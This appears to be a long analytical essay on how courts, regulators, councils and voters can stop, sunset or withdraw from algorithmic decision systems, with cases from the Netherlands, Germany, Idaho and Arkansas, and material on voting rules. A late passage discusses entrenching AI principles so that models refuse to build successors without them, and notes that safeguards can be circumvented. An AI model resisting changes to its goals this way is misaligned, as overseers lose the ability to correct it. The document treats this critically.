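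A court can make an operator stop a system it wants to keep running. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to link records about people's work, taxes, housing and benefits and pick out people to investigate for fraud. Several civil society groups and two individuals sued on 27 March 2018, and a trade union federation later joined them. On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life, because outsiders could not see into the system or check it well enough. The court declared that the law had no binding effect.

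This ruling is about as close as a court comes to rejecting a system as a whole. The judges reviewed the law itself, so nobody had to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person. But they did not ask whether Dutch people wanted such a system, and they found fault with the law "in its current form", so a government could try again with better safeguards.

Police in the German state of Hesse search and link their records with HessenDATA, which runs on Palantir's software. On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state law behind the system was unconstitutional, because it let police analyse people's data too readily. But the court allowed Hesse to keep using the law, under tighter limits, until the end of September 2023 at the latest. Hesse rewrote the law that summer and kept the system. In the same judgment the court immediately struck down a similar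 law in Hamburg, where police had not started using such a system. Two laws are weak evidence, but they suggest that it is easier to get a court to stop a system before officials depend on it.

Regulators can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit, and some can ban a use outright. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because the company had used it without reasonable safeguards. A regulator that can only issue fines is weaker, especially while a fine is under appeal. Pi and colleagues found that when a regulator fined Amazon for how it monitored workers, Amazon continued the monitoring while it appealed.

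A legislature or city council can order a system stopped without finding that anyone has broken the law. In early 2019 a coalition of 26 organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area campaigned against facial recognition, drawing on a long history of surveillance of Black and Muslim Americans. That May, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to ban city agencies from using it. The ordinance also made agencies get public approval before acquiring any new surveillance tool, so residents no longer have to discover a system and organise against it.

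Johnson and colleagues conclude that bans of this kind take much less time and money than arguing in court over laws written for other purposes. Such bans are also easy to undo. New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 the city council allowed it again for investigating violent crime. A city's ban on its own agencies also does not stop shops or landlords from using the same software.

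German employees have a power that most decision subjects lack. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the employees' elected works council before introducing technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. An employer that goes ahead without either an agreement or a board decision risks a court order to stop.

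This is less than a veto, because the chair can side with the employer. It also covers only monitoring, not AI as such. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to make a company block ChatGPT, because employees used it through their own private accounts and the employer could not see their activity. A works council that regrets an agreement can normally end it with three months' notice, but on matters like these the old terms continue until the two sides, or the board, replace them. Employees therefore have far more influence before a system starts than afterwards. Customers and members of the public who are subject to the same system's decisions cannot vote for the works council.

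The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 explicitly mentions stopping a system. At least every two years, platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing companies must evaluate how their automated systems affect the people who work through them, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, including changing the system or, "if appropriate", discontinuing its use. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. As the directive is worded, the platform decides what is appropriate, and workers have no grounds for ending algorithmic management simply because they don't want it. National legislators could go further and let workers' representatives or a labour inspector decide what is appropriate.

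### Idaho, nine years after the settlement

The longest record of what happens after a court victory comes from Idaho. Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor scores what each person can do, and in Idaho a formula turned the scores into a budget. In 2012 many budgets dropped sharply, including one man's, which fell from $52,000 to $34,000.

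Ritchie Eppink, a legal aid lawyer, told the US Senate what followed (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023). He wrote to ask how the state had worked out the new budgets, and its attorneys replied that the method was a trade secret. Thirteen people sued, and within weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the method, which was a set of formulas in hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet. Officials had built the formulas from data in which more than two-thirds of the records were wrong, incomplete or otherwise unusable, and no official could explain why the formulas had cut particular people's budgets. When staff reviewed the resulting budgets by hand, they raised more than 60% of them.

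In March 2016 the court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated the constitutional right to due process, meaning fair treatment by the state. The claimants' side spent more than 2,000 hours of lawyers' and paralegals' time and over $40,000 on experts to get from the first letter to a settlement, which few people on Medicaid could pay for themselves.

The settlement required the state's health department to develop a new way of setting budgets but let it keep using the old formula in the meantime. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) describes most of what happened next.

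| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | The court approves the settlement, which aims for a new tool in about two years |
| January 2020 | The department passes the three-year mark without one |
| December 2020 | The court sets a deadline of June 2022 |
| June 2022 | The department misses the deadline |
| August 2023 | The court rules that the department cannot keep the proposed tool's manual secret |
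| November 2024 | The court appoints a special master, an outside expert who oversees the work |
| March 2025 | The court finds the department in contempt |

Obstruction explains only part of the delay. The department had consulted a working group that included the claimants' lawyers before choosing the new assessment tool. Nobody had foreseen trouble over the manual that assessors follow. The tool's publisher then refused to let claimants see the manual, although, according to Eppink, it sold the manual on its website for $130. After the court ruled for the claimants, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

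Federal funding rules would have required the department to run the old and new tools side by side for a time, and it delayed the new one without asking the court for an extension. The judge held that delay against the department, but not its choice of tool. The judge said it was a close call whether the department had still done enough to comply. As a sanction, the department had to pay one year of the fees that the claimants' lawyers charged for monitoring it.

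The claimants had asked for a much stronger remedy, in which the department would calculate budgets with the old formula only for people who chose it and base everyone else's budget on the care officials had approved for them. The judge refused, because the change would need approval from the federal government and the state legislature, might lead to waiting lists, and would distract from finding a new tool. After more than 13 years on the case, the judge wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

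By September 2025 the department had narrowed the choice to three assessment tools and expected to announce one by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. In January 2026, *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview*, a paper in the Idaho Legislature's records, described the department as having to start over. It also noted that lawmakers could take back money they had approved in 2022 for services linked to the settlement.

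The Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that the legislature cut payments to home support providers by $21.8 million for the year starting July 2026. Some lawmakers argued that the 2022 increase had been meant partly for a budget tool that never arrived. They were also looking for savings across the state budget, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for the cut. Still, the delay gave them an argument for taking money from the services the claimants had sued to protect.

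Under the settlement, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011 while the work continues, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This applies even if the formula calculates a lower figure. The interim rule has probably helped the claimants more than the promise of a new tool. It helps people new to the programme much less, because they have no earlier budget to keep.

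### When the vendor is out of reach

An order against one operator usually leaves the system's maker free to sell it elsewhere. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, as Redden and colleagues record. The company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with one about community policing. Johnson and colleagues report that public records requests showed it had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property. SoundThinking still maintained versions of the forecasting software when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

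A stop order could require the vendor to tell later buyers, including buyers of the underlying code, that the product under a new name is the one Los Angeles gave up. People in another city might want the software, and Los Angeles arguably has no business deciding what their police may buy. But they need to know the product's history to make that choice. Disclosure would respect each city's choice and cost the vendor little except sales to buyers who would object if they knew.

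Vendors often avoid paying for failures as well. When courts ruled against the care algorithm in Arkansas, for example, the state paid the settlement and the vendor paid nothing. Johnson and colleagues argue that vendors should share liability, because otherwise a system can fail in one place and remain profitable in the next.

Clearview AI is harder to deal with because the regulators acted against the vendor itself. It sells searches of a vast collection of face images it gathered from the internet. Data protection authorities in several EU countries fined it for using Europeans' data. Clearview argues that it falls outside their jurisdiction because it is an American company with no office or clients in the EU. It also has no assets there for the authorities to seize, and Pi and colleagues report that it has largely avoided paying.

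Pi and colleagues contrast this with the copyright case against Anthropic, in which authors sued an American company in an American court. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion, destroy its datasets of pirated books and certify that it had done so. The opponents in both disputes were organised and had clear evidence, but only the authors had a court that could enforce the result.

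European authorities can still forbid police forces and companies in Europe from using Clearview, which would protect people from searches there. But American police could continue to search a database that includes the face of someone in Athens, and no order from a European regulator will prevent that until the company has something in Europe to lose or an American court agrees to enforce the order.

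### Decisions the system has already made

Stopping a system leaves its past decisions in place. Johnson and colleagues found that most operators did not review them. As far as they could tell, employers that dropped a hiring tool did not reconsider the applicants it had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen the child welfare cases it had closed. Most operators also paid no compensation. The Dutch government was an exception, paying €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused in the childcare benefits scandal, after a parliamentary inquiry and the cabinet's resignation.

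England's A-level students and Idaho's Medicaid recipients did better, because each person kept the highest grade or budget they had been given. A "whichever is higher" rule is quick, because nobody has to decide which of the old decisions were wrong, and it creates no new losers who might fight the change. But it costs money or makes university courses more crowded. It can't work for a job that has gone to another applicant, though the operator could offer compensation or a fresh assessment for the next vacancy.

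Sometimes nobody can find the people a system affected. SyRI reported people who might be fraudsters, and its rules let agencies use each report for up to two years. The government kept a register of these reports but would tell people whether they were in it only if they asked. The rules also required officials to delete data from SyRI within two years. Deletion protects privacy, but it can destroy the only evidence that a system influenced someone's case. Before a court ends such a system, it needs to preserve a short record of whom the system flagged, when, and what officials then did.

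### What a stop order needs

Suppose a court or legislature orders a benefits office to stop using a model that selects claimants for fraud checks. An order with no further terms would leave the office free to delay, rename the model or keep acting on its old results.

The order needs a deadline and a consequence that takes effect automatically if the office isn't ready by then. Idaho's department missed one deadline after another, and each time the claimants had to go back to court. The benefits office could instead lose the right to act on the model's flags from 1 March, whether or not it has a new method. It would have to keep paying flagged claims until a caseworker had looked at them, so the office would bear the cost of delay instead of the claimants. This should be agreed when the order is made. By 2025, Idaho's judge thought that rewriting the interim rules would only cause more delay.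 The order should also apply during an appeal unless a court suspends it. Otherwise, an operator can carry on until the appeal ends, as Amazon did.

An automatic shutdown could do harm if the model performs a necessary task. An office that could no longer calculate anybody's payment would be worse than one that calculated some payments badly. So after a shutdown, people should by default keep receiving the same amount as their last payment, as in Idaho.

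Someone outside the office has to check that it has stopped using the system. Pi and colleagues recount that New York's police denied having an institutional relationship with Clearview until reporters showed otherwise. The self-driving car company Cruise did not mention in its report to regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. An inspector therefore needs access to contracts, payments and computer logs, and the power to question staff without their managers present.

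Idaho's special master is a useful model, although she arrived almost eight years after the settlement. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), people who use the disability services asked her to speak to them directly, communicate clearly and travel around the state, and she accepted those terms before the court appointed her. She must also seek their views as the work proceeds. This matters because an inspector who answers only to the court might never learn that a caseworker still has the old scores on a second screen.

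The order should require the office to reopen past decisions without waiting for claimants to ask, because most won't, for the same reasons that most people never appeal. Reviewing 100,000 decisions at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 30 people. If 20,000 of those decisions went against the claimant, reviewing only those would be about a year's work for six people. The office could start with the claimants who lost the most, and it could stop collecting any debts that rest on the model's flags until it has reviewed them.

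Lastly, the order has to define what has ended and how it could come back. If it names a product, the office can buy the same thing from Geolitica. It would be better to name the function, here "using a statistical model to choose whom to investigate for fraud", so that the order applies no matter who supplies the software. A definition that broad may cover something harmless, such as a spreadsheet that sorts claims by date, so the office should be able to ask the inspector for a ruling before it buys anything.

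The conditions for return should depend on why the system was rejected. If the model was inaccurate, the office could apply to bring it back with test results from an independent auditor, after a minimum period like Rite Aid's five years. If people rejected the use of any model for this purpose, neither the office nor the inspector should be able to bring it back, whatever the test results. Only the body that rejected it, or the people that body acts for, should be able to do that. Designers can separately choose how hard the rejection is to reverse. In New Orleans, an ordinary council vote was enough to partly reverse a ban after 19 months.

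## Voting thresholds, expiry dates and withdrawal clauses

If New Orleans had required a two-thirds vote to change its ban on facial recognition, the ban might have lasted longer, but a bad ban would also have been harder to correct. Constitution writers have faced this trade-off for more than two centuries and have tried most of the devices that designers of AI-mediated institutions might want to borrow.

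### Amendment, entrenchment and replacement

Most constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws, a feature known as entrenchment. In the United States, an amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 states can block it. Canada has several procedures: most amendments need the approval of the federal Parliament and of seven of the ten provinces that together have at least half the population, but abolishing the monarchy needs the agreement of every province. *Formalism and Democracy in the Design of Amendment Rules* (Landau, 2020) lists the choice between one procedure and several, along with the role of time, among the main issues in designing amendment rules.

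Germany's Basic Law forbids amending some of its principles, including human dignity and democracy. But under its last article, it lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Germans may therefore be able to replace the whole document even though they can't amend some parts of it.

Amending a constitution can be hard to distinguish from replacing it. In *Constitutional Amendment and Dismemberment*, Albert (2018) draws on 14 countries' constitutions to argue that some changes passed as amendments are deliberate efforts to repudiate a constitution's essential characteristics. He calls this "dismemberment".

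Operators of AI systems can also use an old permission to run a different system. Suppose a city council authorises a model that sorts benefit claims so that caseworkers see the most urgent ones first. An update that sorts claims more accurately is a repair, but one that lets the model refuse claims creates a different system, and the council should have to vote on it. The operator has an incentive to call every change a repair, so somebody else should decide which kind of change it is.

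The average predicted lifespan of a constitution is 19 years, and only 14 (1.5%) have reached the age of 100, according to the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution*. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies ambitious executives as a main threat, along with wars and other crises. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, finds that good design can substantially lower the risk. A constitution tends to last longer if it is easy to adapt, involves many groups and is fairly specific. Norway's has survived since 1814 largely because Norwegians could keep changing it.

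If AI systems are similar, the ones that operators repair most readily will be the hardest to get rid of, because each repair satisfies some of the people who were calling for the system to end. That is good for those who wanted a better system, but it leaves people who object to its purpose with fewer allies.

### Votes on the whole constitution

Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, so that nobody would have to campaign to replace it. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, he argued that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", so one generation cannot bind the next. He chose 19 years because he calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about that time. He called enforcing a constitution or law for longer "an act of force".

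Jefferson argued that an expiry date is worth much more to a later generation than the power to repeal whatever it dislikes, because "the people cannot assemble themselves", factions capture the bodies that would have to act, and bribery and private interests sway them. Robodebt's recipients faced a similar problem.

James Madison disagreed. He pointed out that the living benefit from improvements made by the dead and, according to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, argued that these improvements create a debt. He also feared that property rights would become uncertain as each expiry date approached, and that people would fight over what came next. This is a serious objection to ending everything at once, but it has less force against an expiry date for one benefits model, provided people's entitlement to the benefit itself doesn't expire with it.

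Other American constitution writers declared that the people may "alter or abolish" their government, without saying how. In 1841 and 1842, Rhode Island men who were not allowed to vote tried to do this. They held their own convention, adopted a constitution and elected a governor, Thomas Dorr. The existing government suppressed the movement by force, and in 1849 the US Supreme Court declined to decide which government had been lawful. A right to abolish something is therefore of little use unless the law also settles who may call the vote and who must obey the result.

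Several states created procedures for reconsidering their constitutions. Dinan (2022), in *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions*, describes Vermont's council of censors, which met every seven years and could call a convention to propose changes. It led to ten conventions between 1786 and 1870. Today 14 states must regularly ask voters whether to hold a convention. Five ask every ten years, Michigan every 16 and the other eight every 20. The automatic question is meant to bypass legislators, who tend to fear that a convention will weaken the legislature or produce rivals for their seats.

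Voters now almost always reject calls for a constitutional convention. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 19 votes from 1965 to 1984, seven of which led to a convention, and 36 votes from 1986 to 2022, none of which did. Rhode Island's voters rejected a convention in 2024 by 62.6% to 37.4%, according to the unofficial count in the Rhode Island Board of Elections' *2024 General Election* (2024). Michigan's voters rejected one in November 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan* (2026).

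These votes don't show that people are happy with their constitutions, because someone who dislikes the current one may still prefer it to a replacement that nobody has written yet. Dinan reports that voters worry about opening a "Pandora's box", and that organised groups fear losing the provisions they like. *Michigan elections* (House, 2026) describes how unions, businesses and campaign groups spent nearly $3 million opposing the Michigan proposal, warning that a convention could overturn provisions that voters had approved, such as the state's 2022 amendment on abortion.

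A vote on ending an AI system could fail because voters don't know what would replace it. A claimant who hates a benefits model may vote to keep it if the ballot doesn't explain who would calculate payments afterwards. The ballot should name the replacement, and the operator shouldn't treat a vote against an unknown alternative as approval of the model.

The periodic votes also worked better when people had fewer other ways to change the constitution. They produced 25 conventions, most of them in New Hampshire, where the legislature could not propose amendments until 1964. Voters have less need to reopen the whole document once legislators can propose changes to individual clauses.

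Officials can also make an automatic vote fail by how they count it or by refusing to hold it. In Maryland in 2010, 54% of those who answered the question wanted a convention, but the legislature didn't hold one because it required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including people who had left the question blank. Hawaii's legislature did the same in 1996, when 163,869 people voted for a convention and 160,153 against. Oklahoma's legislature refused to put the question on the ballot in 1990, although the state constitution required it. Four years later voters declined to abolish the requirement, and the legislature still refused to hold the vote. concon.info, which recounts these disputes, is sympathetic to conventions, but the vote counts are clear enough. Rules for voting on an AI system should state whose votes count towards the majority and let a court or election official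 call the vote if the operator won't.

Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention* quotes Dinan's further worry that an automatic question may reach voters with little discussion. When a legislature calls for a convention, politicians and journalists have usually discussed the reasons at length. The criticism is fair, but legislators who don't want a convention can avoid that discussion by never calling for one.

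### How an expiry date reverses the burden

A sunset clause ends an authorisation on a set date unless somebody renews it. It matters most when several bodies have to agree. Suppose that a city council, a mayor and a state agency must all approve any decision about a system, and that each wants the system with probability p, independently of the others. If the authorisation is permanent, all three must oppose the system for it to end, which happens with probability (1 − p)³. If the authorisation expires, the system ends unless all three want it, so it ends with probability 1 − p³.

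| Chance that each body wants the system | Chance of repeal, if permanent | Chance of lapse, if it expires |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 14.3% |

The bodies' opinions are the same in both columns. The only difference is whether supporters or opponents have to win over all three.

This large effect depends on the bodies deciding separately. If one party controls all three, they always vote alike, and there is a 50% chance that they want the system, then it has a 50% chance of ending under either rule. The expiry date then only forces them to hold a vote. An expiry date can also give one body too much power, because a mayor could refuse to renew a system that nearly everyone wants until the council gives way on something unrelated.

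Legislators often renew expiring laws with little thought. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* gives examples from British terrorism law. In 2003, only four members spoke when the House of Lords debated renewing a power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, and one of them was the minister proposing the renewal. In 2006, only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing the law behind control orders, which restricted suspects who had not been convicted. Parliamentary rules often limit such debates to an hour and a half. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) reports that in October 2016 the House of Commons approved another five years of powers over terrorism suspects without any debate, though a committee had considered the renewal.

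*Approach with Caution* (2021) argues that without effective review, sunset clauses can help normalize emergency powers. They may do harm even before the first renewal, since legislators who have doubts about a law find it easier to support if they believe it is temporary.

*Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) takes the opposite view. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, expires unless Congress renews it, and Lauenroth argues that this has made Congress deliberate. Congress put no expiry date on its 2001 and 2002 authorisations of military force. Lauenroth thinks expiry dates would almost certainly have narrowed the first and ended the second.

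Both sides have a point, because an expiry date guarantees an opportunity for debate that legislators may not use. Section 702 has organised opponents who prepare for each deadline, but terrorism suspects have few supporters in Parliament, and people on benefits may also have few.

Section 702 also shows that what a law allowed may continue after the law expires. On 12 June 2026 the provision was about to lapse because Congress had not renewed it (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). But a court separately authorises the collection each year, and that authorisation stays valid until its own end date. McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) explained that companies would still have to hand over data, although some lawmakers worried that the companies might challenge this in court. Similarly, what an AI permit allowed could continue after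 the permit expired if the vendor's contract or access to data lasted longer.

### Who votes, and what a minority can block

A simple majority can impose a system on the minority that suffers most from it, while requiring unanimity would let one person block any system. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for a rule between the two in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* In their model, each voter ranks a list of options and marks those they find acceptable. The rule then determines which options have collective consent, which could be all of them or none. Somebody else later chooses among those that pass.

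They propose three reasons for refusing consent to an option:

- too few people accept it;
- it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority;
- a clearly better option exists.

For the first two reasons, they recommend a rule called the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. Suppose S people all find an option unacceptable, A people accept it, and B is the share of all listed options that every one of the S people prefers to it. They can block it if

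S / A > 1 − B

The objectors therefore have more power when they are numerous, when few others support the option, and when they all rank it near the bottom. Dong and colleagues prove that every option that passes has the support of at least half the voters. They also prove that a united minority of s of the n voters can block a share s / (n − s) of the options, whatever the others do.

For example, 100 residents might be considering ten ways to run a benefits office. Twenty disabled residents object to a design that the other 80 accept. S / A is 20/80, or 25%, so the 20 can block the design if they all prefer more than 75% of the list to it. In effect, they can reject their two least favourite designs, whereas under simple majority rule they couldn't reject any.

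Dong and colleagues also tested the recommended rule on five existing datasets, which included 319 cases in which people had judged AI-written answers to ethical questions. In 50 of these cases, a simple majority rule accepted an answer that a united minority should have been able to block in proportion to its size. The recommended rule never did this in any of the datasets, and it never accepted an option that most people found unacceptable. The analysis assumes that people report their views honestly, but they may not if exaggerating helps them block something.

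Whoever writes the list of options can also keep objectors from rejecting AI by adding more AI designs. Suppose 34 of the 100 residents object to any use of AI and the other 66 accept it. If the only options are "use AI" and "don't use AI", S / A is 34/66, or about 52%. The objectors prefer half the list to using AI, so S / A must exceed 50% for them to block it, and it does. Now suppose the operator lists nine AI designs and one without AI. If the 34 objectors rank the designs in the same order, they can block only the five they like least, leaving four AI designs unblocked. People should therefore vote on the purpose before anyone lists designs.

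The same rule can reject every option. If 60 people accept only the AI system and 40 accept only doing without it, each group blocks the other's choice. The office must still pay benefits the next day, so the rules need a default, set in advance, for when no option passes, and whoever chooses that default has a great deal of power.

Deciding who may vote can matter more than the voting formula. In a town of 100,000 adults where 5,000 receive benefits, a united group of claimants could block only about 5% of the options in a town-wide vote. If only claimants voted, they could reject a system that saves other residents money and lose none of their own. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the system running only if a majority of each group votes for it. An employer's job applicants are harder to include, because next year's applicants don't yet know they will apply. The organisers could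 choose voters by lot from the people the system assessed in the past year and pay those chosen to take part.

Some people subject to a system's decisions will want to keep it when others reject it. A claimant who can't easily use the telephone might depend on an automated service that answers in writing at any hour. If the service can run for some people without affecting the rest, the office could keep it for those who choose it. If it can't, the office owes those who depend on it enough notice, uninterrupted payments and a replacement they can use. That seems fairer than letting them veto the withdrawal, which would keep everyone else under the system for as long as anyone relied on it.

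### The case against a right to withdraw

These devices all make an arrangement easier to end, which may make it work less well while it lasts. Legal scholars have mostly debated this problem in relation to secession, where part of a country leaves to govern itself. In *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991), Cass Sunstein argued that a constitution should not include a right to secede, even if secession is sometimes morally justified. A region with that right could threaten to leave whenever it wanted a concession, even on matters unrelated to its reasons for leaving. Ordinary disputes would then turn into disputes about whether the country should continue, and people would be less willing to compromise or invest in common projects.

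*Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar, 2006) uses a mathematical model to show that a right to leave can hurt even those who have it. Each member of a union benefits when the others keep its rules but would prefer to break them a little itself. Members can't see clearly what the others do, so when results look bad enough, they all retaliate by complying less for a time. Retaliation hurts everyone, and fear of it keeps members mostly compliant. In an example with three members and a penalty of 2, each member falls one-ninth short of full compliance. By the same formula, halving the penalty would double the shortfall to two-ninths.

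A member with a fairly good alternative would leave rather than endure a harsh penalty. The union must therefore make its penalties milder, and everyone complies less. What happens depends on how good the alternative is:

- If it is very poor, it has no effect, because nobody would ever use it.
- If it is a little better, the union survives with milder penalties and all its members are worse off.
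- If it is better still, no stable union is possible, even though the members would have done better in a well-run one.
- If it is better than the union at its best, the members leave and benefit.

Bednar concludes that when members would gain more from a thriving union than from leaving it, they should agree to make leaving as unattractive as possible.

This seems to contradict the earlier game between the translator and the platform, in which a slightly better alternative was enough to win back lost pay. But the translator and the platform were dividing something that already existed, whereas Bednar's members must cooperate to produce something to divide. Her argument would apply to hospitals that pool their records to train a diagnostic model. If a hospital can leave as soon as the others penalise it for careless data, the data will get worse for all of them. The argument applies much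 less to the patients, who have no rules to enforce on one another and may never have agreed to join.

Daniel Weinstock defended a legal right to secede in *Constitutionalizing the Right to Secede* (2001). He argued that people who want to secede will try whether or not the constitution allows it, so a demanding legal procedure is better than having them act outside the law. The procedure can require a clear question, a large majority or a waiting period, which makes the right hard to use as a casual threat.

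The European Union has such a procedure in Article 50 of its main treaty. A member state that decides to leave notifies the others, and its membership ends after two years unless they agree on an earlier date or all agree to an extension. Britain voted to leave in June 2016 by 51.9% to 48.1%, gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after several extensions. Before the vote, its government had used the coming referendum to negotiate concessions from the other members, much as Sunstein would have expected. But the EU survived, and no other member has left since. This is only one case, and Britain's difficulties may have deterred others more than the procedure did.

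Article 50 also could not make up for the UK's lack of an agreed alternative to membership. The referendum did not ask voters what relationship with the EU should replace it, and Parliament rejected the government's withdrawal deal three times in 2019. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that a country could cancel its notice before leaving. A similar notice period for AI systems would give the operator time to prepare and let people change their minds. It should have a firm limit, because an operator that can extend it alone has little reason to prepare.

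### Time-limited permits for AI systems

Public bodies could be required to get a permit before using AI to make or shape decisions about people, and the permit could expire after, say, three years. This would weaken Sunstein's worry about constant threats, because opponents could normally end the system only at renewal. The operator and its staff could plan for the years in between. Courts and regulators with the power to order an urgent stop for serious harm could still do so.

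To avoid the gap in Section 702, the vendor's contract and the office's access to data should end on the same day as the permit. Several months before the vote, the office should also have to publish its error rates, the appeals it lost and the cases it settled, so that opponents have time to use them. Extending the permit automatically because the council ran out of time would defeat the purpose of the expiry date.

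Renewals could easily become routine. A city with 60 systems on three-year permits would consider about 20 a year, and its councillors would probably stop reading the documents for each one. The city could reserve full votes for systems that affect people's income, housing, liberty or children, and let an official renew the rest unless enough residents object. For the most serious systems, the people subject to them could vote as well. Everyone would know the renewal date in advance, which helps people act together for the reasons Fearon gives.

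A short permit causes frequent disruption and may discourage an office from training staff for a system it could lose next year, while a long permit lets dependence grow. McDaniel cites a US government count that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing now draws on Section 702 material. When so much relies on a tool, legislators voting on renewal may have to think more about what stopping would disrupt than about whether they would authorise it today.

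### Who can amend a model's principles

A permit controls how an office uses a model, but the company that developed the model also decides how it should behave. Developers record these decisions in documents called model specifications or constitutions, and train their models to follow them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that this training sometimes fails. Even when it works, the developer can amend the document. An office might get permission to use a model that refuses to guess at a claimant's health, and the developer might later change that rule for all its customers. The permit should therefore name the version of the model and require fresh approval if the model's principles change in a way that matters to claimants.

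Anthropic, for example, writes, revises and publishes a constitution for its Claude models. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to have about 1,000 Americans help draft an alternative, and trained an experimental model on the result. The participants could not make Anthropic adopt their version for its products. Outsiders can read and criticise the published constitution, but they have no vote on amendments.

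In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the principles a company writes for its AI lack democratic legitimacy, however sensible they are. He proposes that ordinary citizens deliberate on and write the principles, and that "AI courts" build up case law on how to apply them. This would give people a much stronger claim over the rules than a consultation does. But a single model may serve people in more than a hundred countries, and it is unclear which public should write its constitution. A country or city could more easily write binding principles for the systems its own public bodies use, and buy only models that meet them.

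Once people have good principles, they may want to entrench them. Patell and Guest consider entrenching them to reassure other countries that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, and institutional rules could make that commitment hard to remove. The guarantee would be much stronger if each AI system refused to help build any successor that lacked the commitment.

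Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible today. People can often get models to do things their developers meant to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of the training. They also warn that the guarantee, if it worked, would deliberately suppress the ability to change an AI system's goals, which researchers often regard as necessary for preventing accidents. The same technology could lock in principles that somebody had chosen badly or maliciously.

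Even well-intentioned principles can cause trouble. Officials might adopt a sensible-sounding rule that an AI system must always minimise fraud in public spending, and people might learn only later how many honest claimants it harms. They could amend or replace an ordinary constitution containing that rule, but if every available AI system refused to help build a successor without it, they would have to build one without AI's help.

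## Keeping a workable alternative

A city council that votes against renewing a benefits model still has to pay benefits the next morning. Its fallback is the people, skills, data and procedures that can do the work without the AI system. An institution that lets its fallback go may keep the legal right to stop the system but find stopping too disruptive to be a real choice, a condition usually called lock-in.

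Most institutions that stopped a system quickly had something else to use. Pi and colleagues point to disputes over England's exam grades, Stanford's vaccine algorithm and two chatbots, all four of which ended in the year they began. Each organisation had an alternative it could easily switch to. But the harm in each case was also immediate and easy to trace to somebody's decision, so the alternative doesn't fully explain why the system was stopped quickly.

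The alternative to one of the chatbots was to offer nothing. In May 2023 the public learned that the US National Eating Disorders Association had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and that it planned to replace them with a chatbot called Tessa. Five days later, as Johnson and colleagues recount, an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that might trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. Two days after that, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. This was easy because nothing else depended on the chatbot. But the helpline staff had already lost their jobs, so someone who wanted to talk to a person was no better off.

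Systems that decide about people usually have more depending on them. In São Paulo, the authorities defending facial recognition in the metro argued that abandoning it would cost more than keeping it. An institution can make this true by letting its fallback deteriorate.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas's Medicaid programme, like Idaho's, pays for carers to visit disabled people at home. Before 2016 a nurse visited each applicant and decided how many hours of care they should get, according to The Markup (2020). The Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* describes these assessors as having wide leeway. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm called RUGs ("resource utilization groups") to make the decision instead. It sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their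 answers to a questionnaire, and the group determined the hours.

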